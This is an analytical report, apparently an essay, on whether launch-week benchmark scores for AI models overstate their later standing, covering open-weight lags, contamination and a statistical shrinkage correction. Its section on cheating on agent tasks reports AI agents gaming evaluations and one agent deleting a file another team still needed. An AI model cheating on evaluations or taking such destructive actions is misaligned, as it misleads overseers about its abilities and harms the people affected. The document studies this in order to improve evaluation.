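| Claude Fable 5 | 2.02 | 1.73 |

Together they kept about two-thirds of their lead. A correlation of 0.67 would produce the same result, so these falls are weak evidence that anyone inflated the launch scores. Two broad indices should agree more closely than two single benchmarks, so inflation may explain part of the falls. However, groups of four to ten models are too small to detect it. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro fell much further than the formula predicts.

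Regression to the mean can also raise a score. Astra launched near the bottom of its group, so a typical model in its position would score somewhat higher later. An analyst who studies only disappointing launches, or only leaders, will find that many of the scores move toward the average.

One remedy is to select models with one index and measure their launch standing with another. If an analyst chose models for their high rank at Artificial Analysis but took their launch scores from Epoch, luck on the first index wouldn't affect the gap. Epoch scored Fable 5 one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro at launch, according to ProPakistani, and 0.3 points behind it in August. This counts as a lost place, but the change is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

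### Remembered failures and missing models

Llama 4 Maverick is on most people's list of launches because it went wrong. Counting its arena result as a fall would change the total from two falls and one rise to three falls and one rise, but the extra fall would come from a case chosen for its outcome. Astra has the same problem in the other direction, because it became famous for recovering quickly. The launches that are easiest to forget, because they led to neither a scandal nor a surprise, show what normally happens.

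Missing scores can also bias the sample. GPT-5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 drop out of the count because they lack a comparable score at one of the two dates. If evaluators lose interest in disappointing models sooner, the models that drop out will more often be those whose scores fell. An analyst should report how many launches met the inclusion rule and how many had complete data.

Losing access to a model can also interrupt the later assessment. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 soon after its launch because of a US government directive. Practitioners couldn't keep testing it during the suspension, so an assessment fixed at 30 days after launch would have reflected less experience with Fable 5 than with most models.

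### Later yardsticks that repeat the launch test

If the later assessment uses the same tests as the launch index, the gap will tend towards zero and any launch-week error will persist. This explains the zeros for Sol and Opus 5. Versions 4.1 and 4.1.1 give the same weights to the same tests, and Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 had each gained exactly two points by Artificial Analysis' ranking of 1 September. The two zeros are therefore barely a test of the launch scores.

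The overlap is sometimes harder to notice. Doroshenko's digest lists the Artificial Analysis index among its benchmarks, along with several of the tests that make up the index, so a model could benefit more than once from a lucky launch score. AA-Briefcase was a separate private test when Kimi K3 came second on it in July, but it joined the index in September with a weight of 15%. An analyst should therefore list the tests behind both scores and, where possible, recalculate the later one without the shared tests.

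### Models that change under the same name

A gap is meaningful only if both scores belong to the same model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 on version 4.1 in June, seven points below GLM-5.2's score when that model joined the index. In August, Willison reported that "DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813" was level with GLM-5.2 at 53. The suffix identifies an updated release. Anyone who recorded both scores under "DeepSeek V4 Pro" would find a positive gap of nine points for a model that had been replaced.

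Some model names are designed to refer to different models over time. Google's gemini-flash-latest always points to its newest Flash model, and Willison changed his software to record which model had actually answered. Raschka checks the exact model identifier and the index version before updating a score in his gallery. One model can also have several names. Doroshenko's digest ranks "GPT-5 (Thinking, High)" 11th and "GPT-5 (High)" 58th, although the labels appear to describe the same model at the same setting.

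Fable 5's scores are also hard to compare because they can include another model's answers. When Fable's safeguards block a request, an evaluator can pass the task to Claude Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis used Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks. If a later evaluator counts those tasks as failures, Fable's score will drop even if the model has not changed.

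### Judges who become stricter

People's standards can change even when a model does not. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 1.26 million arena votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, which would add about ten points over six months. The same voters became harsher over time, and the trend remained after controlling for question type.

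The relative verdicts were much more stable. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner showed no trend. An analyst can therefore compare practitioners' preferences between a model and a fixed rival at two dates, but a reviewer who calls the model "excellent" in June and "mediocre" in December may have become used to better models.

Arena ratings need similar care. *CHARM* (2025), a paper on correcting AI judges with arena data, records two models whose ratings rose by 43 and 62 points between two dates. Most of the rise was common to both, so the difference between them changed by only 19 points. Differences between ratings can also mislead if a rival has left the arena. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues where users' questions changed over time, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking. The fixed group should therefore contain only models still collecting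 votes at the later date.

### Published research

No published study appears to have tracked launch gaps over a large set of models. The closest is *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which tests how well a few scores for a new model predict its others. For each target, the method learns only from models released earlier, as a forecaster on launch day would have to. These are the typical errors for three of the models, in percentage points:

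| Model | One known score | Five known scores | Ten known scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.0 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

A handful of launch-week results can therefore predict a model's other benchmark scores fairly well. But the study doesn't separate launch-week scores from those recorded months later, and it predicts only benchmark scores, not votes or practitioners' opinions. Llama 4 Maverick's benchmark scores were among the easier ones to predict, yet its released version ranked 30 places lower in the arena than the version Meta had promoted.

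## Testing whether gaps follow the developer or the type of model

Eight comparable launches are too few to estimate a typical gap for all models, let alone for each developer. The type of model may still predict some gaps. Many people suspect that open-weight models look better in launch week than they turn out to be. If so, buyers could allow for this in launch-week scores without waiting for later assessments. Open-weight models also offer the best evidence, because several evaluators have tried the same ones on both familiar and unfamiliar tests.

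### How far open-weight models trail

Analysts usually express an open-weight model's deficit as a lag, meaning the time since closed models first reached the same score. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured this lag at a series of score thresholds, set 5 percentage points apart on most benchmarks. For each threshold, it counted the months between the release of the first closed model to reach it and the release of the first open-weight model to do so. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, which passed several of the same thresholds, on 20 January 2025. The lag at each of those thresholds was therefore 4.3 months.

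The method gives wrong results if a benchmark never tested the model that would have reached a threshold first. Claude Opus 4.7 judged where this was likely, and the analysts overruled it in some cases, always to keep a threshold it had rejected. In the remaining data, about 110 points, the leading open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones.

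An open-weight model whose launch scores come mostly from public tests would therefore look about four months more advanced than it later would on private tests. This negative launch gap would recur with each release.

Several features of the data probably exaggerate this difference. Evaluators often run private tests on Chinese open-weight models through outside hosts, whose faults can lower the scores. This problem is common enough that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a separate index in August to measure how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves. In addition, the first model to pass a threshold has often been lucky (the winner's curse), and closed models have more chances to pass early by luck because most benchmarks test more of them.

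Some of the private tests are also only partly private. OpenAI has access to much of FrontierMath, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have passed through developers' services. This exposure could raise closed models' scores and make open-weight models look further behind. Among the public tests, four of the nine benchmarks rely largely on scores submitted by developers or other people, as do the open-weight models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Comparing private with public tests therefore partly means comparing independent with self-reported results.

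Other measurements on private tasks give a shorter lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's time horizons, which come from private tasks, and found that open models reached the same task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. That is no worse than the lag on public benchmarks. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months on its index since January 2026, up from three months in an earlier estimate.

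The trend over time also depends on the measure used. In *Prediction*, a June article for the AI company Doubleword, Dborin (2026) extrapolated the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. When Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 separate tests, the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December.

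*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic about open models. They argue that each era has its own benchmarks, and that open models take about half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. An updated DeepSeek R1 took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, while Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. But they chose the tests and models for each era themselves, and they acknowledge that developers can easily train for public benchmarks.

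### The larger deficit on version 5 of the index

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, went from 3 points behind the leader to 12 when version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index counted private tests more heavily. This seems to confirm that private tests expose weaknesses in open-weight models, although Kimi's developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hadn't yet released its weights. The best models that people could already download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, were 26 points behind the leader.

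The results on individual tests don't fit this explanation. The table combines Artificial Analysis' scores with the privacy labels in its methodology:

| Test | Private? | Best score | Best open-weight score | Deficit in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | No | 68% | 37% | 31 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 63% | 34% | 29 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Yes | 72% | 45% | 27 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 46% | 28% | 18 |
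| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | No | 67% | 67% | 0 |

Both the largest and the smallest deficits are on public tests. On the weighted index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 12 points below Claude Opus 5.5, the overall leader. About 3.1 of those points came from HLE-Diamond and 3.8 from Terminal-Bench-Science, so two public tests account for more than half of the deficit.

Terminal-Bench-Science was new, which may explain part of the result, since developers had had little time to prepare for it. Newness explains less about HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version of an exam that had long been public. Subject and difficulty are more likely explanations. Kimi K3.1 Pro led every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has the same format as Terminal-Bench-Science, so the obstacle was the scientific work rather than working in a terminal. HLE-Diamond also demands specialist knowledge, and even Opus 5.5 answered only 58%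 of its knowledge questions correctly.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and a small American model

CAISI (2026) compared familiar and unfamiliar tests more directly when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI published its findings on 1 May, a week after the model's release, so the difference comes from the choice of tests rather than from later events.

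These are CAISI's own scores for V4 Pro and two closed American models. A held-out test is one that CAISI considers free of contamination:

| Test | Held out? | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, puzzles | Yes | 63% | – | 46% |
| PortBench, translating programs | Yes | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking | No | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | No | 79% | 73% | 74% |
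| FrontierScience | No | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond, science | No | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, mathematics | No | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024, mathematics | No | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025, mathematics | No | 94% | 92% | 96% |

V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on average on the last six tests, but about 16 points lower on the first three. Two of those three are held out, which suggests contamination or tuning. But the third uses challenges from a public hacking platform, and V4 Pro trailed by almost as much on that test.

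GPT-5.4 mini's results weaken the case for the contamination theory. CAISI chose it for a cost comparison because it was the only American model that was neither significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks nor significantly more expensive per token. Although it is a closed American model, its results follow nearly the same pattern as V4 Pro's. It almost matches Opus 4.6 on the science and mathematics tests but falls far behind on PortBench and hacking. V4 Pro beat it by an average of three points across the last six tests and still led by three points on PortBench.

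Saturation could produce this pattern in any second-tier model, since all three models scored at least 90% on the mathematics tests. V4 Pro scored a few points higher than GPT-5.4 mini on those tests, which might reflect tuning or greater mathematical ability. One pair of models can't settle this, but it shows that an open-weight model can be weak on unfamiliar tests without being unusual.

The eight-month figure also depends on how CAISI combines its results. CAISI gives equal weight to five subjects, and ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking test are each the only test in their subject. PortBench counts for half of software engineering, so these three tests, V4 Pro's worst, make up half of the total. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used the Artificial Analysis index instead and put the same model only 2.2 months behind.

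Outsiders can't fully check the evaluation either. CAISI built PortBench, keeps it private, and has not yet published the detailed description it promised. The agency is part of the US Department of Commerce and headlined an earlier report on DeepSeek "Finds Shortcomings and Risks", so readers may wonder whether it wanted an unflattering result.

CAISI took some precautions against this. It committed to its tests before seeing the results, ran V4 Pro on cloud-based processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to rule out faults. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. But reproducing a question-and-answer score doesn't show that the model ran equally well as an agent, and agent tasks account for much of V4 Pro's deficit.

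### Kimi K3's uneven results

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledged that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and described "a noticeable gap in user experience". Artificial Analysis also ranked it third, behind the same two models. The developer's overall assessment therefore agreed with the outside index, and the Axios headline claimed more than either.

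Moonshot's table was more favourable to Kimi K3 than its text was. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 35 benchmarks in the table. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent. None tested cybersecurity or long texts, and scaling01 thought none was a serious test of mathematics.

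The harness mattered little in at least one case. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 67.5 in Moonshot's own harness and 67.3 in the standard one.

Outside tests soon covered the missing subjects. The Decoder reported Epoch AI's finding that Kimi K3 solved about 39% of FrontierMath Tier 4, while some American models solved nearly 90%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, found a similar weakness in hacking. On ExploitBench, the model gained full control of a target in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

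Kimi K3 did much better on some other tests, including a private one. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it an Elo rating of 1543 on AA-Briefcase, second only to Fable 5's 1574. At that difference, judges would prefer Fable's work in about 54% of comparisons. The table sorts four results by privacy and by how close the model came to the leaders:

| | Close to the leaders | Far behind |
|---|---|---|
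| Private tasks | AA-Briefcase, office projects: 1543, against 1574 | FrontierMath Tier 4: about 39%, against nearly 90% |
| Public tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.1, on Moonshot's figures: 88.3%, against 88.8% | ExploitBench: full control in 0 of 41 tasks, against about 20 |

Kimi K3's results varied with the subject of the test, not with whether the test was private. It nearly matched the best models at office work and programming but was far behind at advanced mathematics and hacking. Its first place in Arena's votes on web pages fits this pattern, since building web pages is also programming. The hacking study was preliminary. Its testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller difference.

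The measured lag depends on the mix of subjects an index covers. By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but 5.3 months behind on a preliminary estimate of Epoch's index, which gave more weight to mathematics and general knowledge. The lag is longer still on Epoch's separate cybersecurity index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that index, is 6–7 months behind.

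None of these tests measured which model practitioners prefer to use. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attributed the mismatch partly to Anthropic's software and largely to the benchmarks' limits as a guide to real work.

### Do Chinese models lose more on new questions?

If Chinese developers tuned their models more closely to known tests, their scores should fall more than Western models' scores when the questions change but the subject and format stay the same. The AIME mathematics competition can test this because it has new problems every year. One analysis compared 19 entries on the 2024 and 2025 problems. The seven Chinese entries lost 21% of their score on average, and the twelve Western ones lost 10%. People did slightly better in 2025, so the new problems don't seem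 to have been harder.

The p-value was 0.09, so a difference at least this large would occur about 9% of the time if the two groups were really alike. Replications with other evaluators' scores found smaller differences. Chinese models lost 19.4% and Western ones 15.6% in data from the research group GAIR, and 11.2% and 10.8% in data from Vals AI. Both replications were noisier because they included many weak models, but they offer little support for a large difference between Chinese and Western models.

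Entries with similar scores in 2024 show how much the developers within each country differ:

| Model | Developer's country | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | United States | 90.3% | 88.3% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | China | 89.3% | 76.0% | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | 88.7% | 87.7% | 1.0 |
| MiniMax M1 | China | 84.7% | 61.0% | 23.7 |
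| Qwen3 235B | China | 84.0% | 82.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 82.3% | 73.3% | 9.0 |

The score for Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell no more than o3's and less than Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The seven Chinese entries came from only four developers. Two of the entries, apparently the same version of Kimi K2 under different names, dropped by 12 and 20 points, which shows how much the result for a single model can vary.

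The Western average is just as fragile because it depends heavily on GPT-4o, whose score fell from 15% to 6%, a relative loss of 60%. Without GPT-4o, the average Western loss would be about 6%. The training data for some models may also have included the 2025 problems.

In this comparison, every Chinese model was open-weight and every Western one was closed. Even if the difference were certain, open weights, smaller training budgets or the habits of a few companies could explain it as well as country could. The older GSM1k results show that tuning isn't limited to China, since all six of Microsoft's Phi models did worse on the copied test.

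### Whether individual developers have a recurring gap

Some evidence suggests that developers give their models lasting strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for these using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The technique then finds further sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, that capture the most remaining variation.

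The first component accounted for about half the variation. All its main weights were positive and similar in size, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest. Epoch calls this general capability. The second component had positive weights on tests of operating computers and completing office tasks, and negative weights on tests of video, vision and hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

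This second component was only borderline significant when Epoch compared it with the components of random data. Epoch also filled in missing scores from each model's five nearest neighbours, which could make similar models look more alike than they are. The models at both ends of the component date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the pattern matches Anthropic's emphasis on agents and programming, and it was still present in September 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra on the software part of Epoch's index but trailed it on mathematics.

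Specialisation alone can produce a gap at every launch. Suppose a developer's models beat a rival's by 10 points on agent tasks and trail by 10 on mathematics. An index that gives agent tasks 40% of the weight and mathematics 60% puts them 2 points behind:

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2

For users who spend 70% of their time on agent tasks and 30% on mathematics, the developer's models would be 4 points ahead. The launch gap is +6, although nobody has made a mistake or tuned anything. This gap will recur as long as the developer keeps its speciality and the index keeps its weights. But it isn't a fixed property of the developer, because it will have the opposite sign for users who mostly do mathematics.

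Cloutier and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.5 on their benchmarks but not in use. Similarly, they later preferred Fable 5 to Kimi K3. Both examples suggest a positive gap for Claude, but they come from the same firm, whose engineers had long worked mainly with Claude. The firm also credits the software around Opus 4.5 as well as the model.

The eight launches with comparable scores don't show a developer effect. Anthropic's three models kept their rank, one of OpenAI's two kept its rank and the other rose, one of Google's two kept its rank and the other fell, and xAI's only model fell slightly. The gaps had a standard deviation of about 0.45 on the common scale. With that variation, an analyst would need about 35 launches from each of two developers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3. Even at one release every 51 days, the average that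 Cloutier and colleagues give for OpenAI and Anthropic, this would take almost five years. By then, both companies might have changed how they train their models.

### Small and distilled models

GPT-5.4 mini's results suggest that small models, regardless of developer, look closer to the leaders on familiar tests than on hard ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, another example, scored 36 at maximum effort on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, above every open-weight model available to download. But it scored only 20% on Terminal-Bench-Science, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%. A buyer who had seen only easier tests would have underestimated that difference.

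Many smaller models are trained partly through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. This could produce uneven skills, because the smaller model would learn most about the topics its developer asked the stronger model about. The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3's weakness in hacking supports an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, that Moonshot had distilled an Anthropic model. Distillation could plausibly cause this weakness, because the public versions of leading American models have safeguards against hacking requests and so would provide few examples of hacking to train on.

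However, safeguards wouldn't explain the equally large deficit in mathematics, and a developer that put programming first would get the same results. scaling01 thinks distillation contributed something to the progress of Chinese models, but also lists less suspicious causes: followers can see which methods worked, and the skills in the Artificial Analysis index are easy to train for. scaling01 also guesses that Fable 5 is a smaller, distilled version of Claude Mythos Preview, and puts the two only about a point apart on Epoch's scale. If that is right, a company can distill its own model without losing much capability.

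### Cheating on agent tasks

A model that cheats can get credit for work it hasn't done. Suppose it honestly solves 50 of 100 tasks and cheats on 10 others. If the marking software misses six of these, the model scores 56%. A rival that honestly solves 54 would rank lower in launch week, then overtake it once users discovered the faulty work. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests and warns that it can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks.

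Models differ enormously in how often they do this. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures cheating by 20 models in 25 private scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. These are some of the rates:

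| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, ranks AI agents by how often they cheat. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but the two lowest places went to closed models. Rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so you can't reliably predict a model's rate from its developer.

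The ranking of developers also varies between tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from the British institute's hacking tests, with 475 runs per model. The rates were 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 12.6% for its GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.4% for its GPT-5.5, compared with 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Those models are older and the tasks were different, so both sets of results can be right.

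Nobody has yet shown that models with high cheating rates fall further after launch. The rates come from scenarios that Gray Swan designed to tempt an agent, and a benchmark may offer fewer opportunities to cheat or detect more of the cheating. An evaluator could test the link by reviewing the runs behind a launch score, removing the credit for cheating, and checking whether the corrected score predicts later opinion better than the original.

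### Separating country, open weights and size

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and many are also cheaper and trained with less computing power than their American rivals. When the 17-benchmark analysis counted only Chinese open-weight models, the results since July 2024 hardly changed. This doesn't show that country causes the gaps, because both versions included nearly the same models.

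Separating these factors requires the rarer combinations, closed Chinese models and open American ones. Epoch AI's data include all four combinations from a two-month period in 2025. Epoch considers its estimates of computing power for the two closed models speculative:

| Model | Country | Access | Training computation, in 10²⁴ operations | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | Closed | 66 | 150.0 |
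| gpt-oss-120b | United States | Open weights | 4.9 | 140.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | Closed | 15 | 144.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | China | Open weights | 4.8 | 145.8 |

The open American model scored nine points below the closed one, GPT-5, but OpenAI had used about 13 times as much computation for GPT-5. The open Chinese model scored about a point higher than the closed Chinese one, well within the margin of error. It also scored higher than the open American model, which used almost the same amount of computation. Neither open models nor Chinese models consistently scored lower. In Raschka's more recent measurement, Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

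These figures measure how good the models are, not how far their scores fall after launch. Testing launch gaps in the same way would require pairs of models that have similar launch scores and prices and differ in only one other respect. CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini comes close, although the two models differ in both country and access. CAISI rated V4 Pro 800 overall and GPT-5.4 mini 749, so the open Chinese model did at least as well as the closed American one on the full set of tests.

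Size and price can't fully explain the gaps either. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than earlier open-weight models, and in July it cost $0.94 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, nearly as much as GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04. It was still far behind in mathematics and hacking.

After these checks, leading open-weight models still tend to trail by more on difficult or unfamiliar tests than on the public ones their developers feature at launch. The extra lag ranges from almost nothing on METR's tasks to about six months in CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro. At least one small closed model has the same weakness, so open weights may be more a sign of the problem than its cause. The evidence doesn't establish a separate effect of Chinese origin, and no developer has enough comparable launches to show a recurring gap of its own.

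## Calculating a discount and using it in forecasts

No developer has had enough comparable launches to justify a deduction specific to that developer, but a reader can correct a launch-week score for measurement error. The right correction depends on how noisy the score is and how far it is from the score expected before launch. A fixed deduction, such as 5% off every score, doesn't account for either.

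### The shrinkage formula

Suppose a developer's earlier models suggest that its next one will score about 50 on an index, and it then scores 56. Statisticians call the expected value the prior. The model may really be better than expected, but luck may also have raised its score, so the best estimate lies between 50 and 56. Shrinkage moves the score part of the way back towards the prior:

estimate = prior + w × (score − group bias − prior)

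w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ (tau) is the standard deviation of true ability around the prior, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the error in a launch score. Group bias is the average amount by which launch scores overstate the ability of models of the same type. It should be zero unless there is evidence of such a bias.

The weight *w* comes from averaging the prior and the score in proportion to their precision, which is one divided by the variance. The prior has a precision of 1/τ² and the score has a precision of 1/σ², so the score's share of the total is:

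(1/σ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²) = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

For example, if τ is 4 and σ is 3, then *w* is 16/25, or 0.64, and the estimate is 50 + 0.64 × 6 = 53.8. A group bias of 2 points lowers it to 50 + 0.64 × 4 = 52.6. The estimate has a standard error of √(τ²σ² / (τ² + σ²)), or 2.4 points, so without the group bias the 95% interval runs from about 49 to 58.5.

The same formula raises a disappointing score. If the model had scored 45, the estimate would be 46.8.

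Shrinkage can also reverse a ranking when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose two models both have a prior mean of 50 and a τ of 4. Model A scores 56 on a broad index with a σ of 1, and model B scores 57 on a few small tests with a σ of 4. The estimates are 55.6 for A and 53.5 for B, so A is probably better despite its lower score.

The discount should grow as models become more alike. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking. If τ fell from 4 to 2 and σ stayed at 3, *w* would fall to 0.31, and the estimate for the model that scored 56 would be 51.8.

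### Estimating the inputs from past launches

For each past launch, an analyst needs three scores on the same scale: the score expected before the launch (the prior), the launch-week score and a later score. A simple prior is the score of the developer's previous model plus the developer's average gain over the last few releases. The prior must use only information available before the launch, or it will seem more accurate than it was.

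These figures give the inputs as follows:

- Group bias is the average of launch score minus later score across all the group's launches.
- For σ, take the standard deviation of those same differences and divide it by √2. This assumes that the launch and later scores are about equally noisy.
- For τ, take the variance of launch score minus prior, after removing any group bias, then subtract σ² and take the square root.

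If the differences between launch and later scores have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, σ is about 3. If the differences between launch scores and their priors have a standard deviation of 5 points, τ is √(25 − 9), or 4.

This σ includes both chance and disagreements between tests that measure different things, so it is larger than the statistical error of the launch index alone. For version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, that error is at most about 1.5 points. The larger figure is the right one for predicting a later consensus.

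Without later scores, an analyst can calculate a minimum for σ from the test itself. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares many pairs of models question by question and reports a rule of thumb for the standard error of the difference between two models' scores. If a model answers a share *p* of *N* questions correctly, with one attempt at each, this standard error is about √(p(1 − p)/N). For a score of 57% on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, that is about 6 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's launch table was two points, a third of that standard error.

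Repeated attempts reduce only the error from a model's varying answers, not the error from the choice of questions, but Wang found that varying answers usually caused more of the error when comparing two models. For two models that solve about half of the 164 problems in HumanEval, an older coding test, the smallest significant difference depends on the method:

| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
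| Compare the two overall scores | 11 points |
| Compare the models' results on each problem | 8 points |
| Compare each problem and average many attempts | 2–4 points |

Evaluators who publish results for individual questions make the more precise comparisons possible. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates the intervals and runs the tests on such data.

### What to do with only a handful of launches

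With eight launches, the 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from about two-thirds of the estimate to twice the estimate. If the estimate of σ is 3, the interval is therefore 2 to 6. Across that range, the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and the estimate for the model that scored 56 falls from 54.8 to 51.8. An analyst should report this range instead of a single figure.

Pooling all developers' launches gives steadier estimates of τ and σ than estimating them separately for each developer. A weight of about two-thirds is a reasonable starting point, because the four launch-week leaders with suitable later scores on Epoch AI's index kept about that share of their lead. Their lead was measured against a group average instead of a forecast, so the figure is only a rough guide.

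A group's bias should also be shrunk toward zero when it is estimated from only a few launches. Suppose a group's scores were 2 points too high on average over four launches, with a standard deviation of 3. The standard error of that average is 1.5. If real biases typically differ between groups by about 1 point, the weight is 1² / (1² + 1.5²), or 0.31, so the bias shrinks from 2 points to about 0.6. The estimate for the model that scored 56 becomes 53.5. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, recommends no special trick for such problems but points to two older papers that use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method shrinks the biases automatically because it estimates the differences within and between groups together.

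The usual objection to this method is that the prior is a matter of opinion. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from, and readers of the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* raised the same problem. It is less serious for AI models than for a one-off business decision, because major developers release several models a year and leave a record on which to base the prior. An analyst can also vary the prior to show how much it matters. In the illustration, moving it from 50 to 48 lowers the estimate from 53.8 to 53.1, and moving it to 52 raises the estimate to 54.6.

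### How much luck helps the winner

The top score in a group tends to be too high even if each score is correct on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed this problem for decision-makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value. Ben-Haim reproduces their figures for equally good options with independent errors:

| Candidates | Average excess of the highest score | Excess if σ is 3 points |
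|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 4.6 |

With more candidates, one is more likely to have a large positive error. But the excess grows slowly, reaching only about 2σ with 30 candidates.

On average, the winner's score is at least as high as its ability, whatever the models' abilities. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best model, and its ability is no higher than that model's. So the winner's error, meaning its score minus its ability, is at least as large as the best model's error. The best model's error averages zero, so the winner's error averages zero or more.

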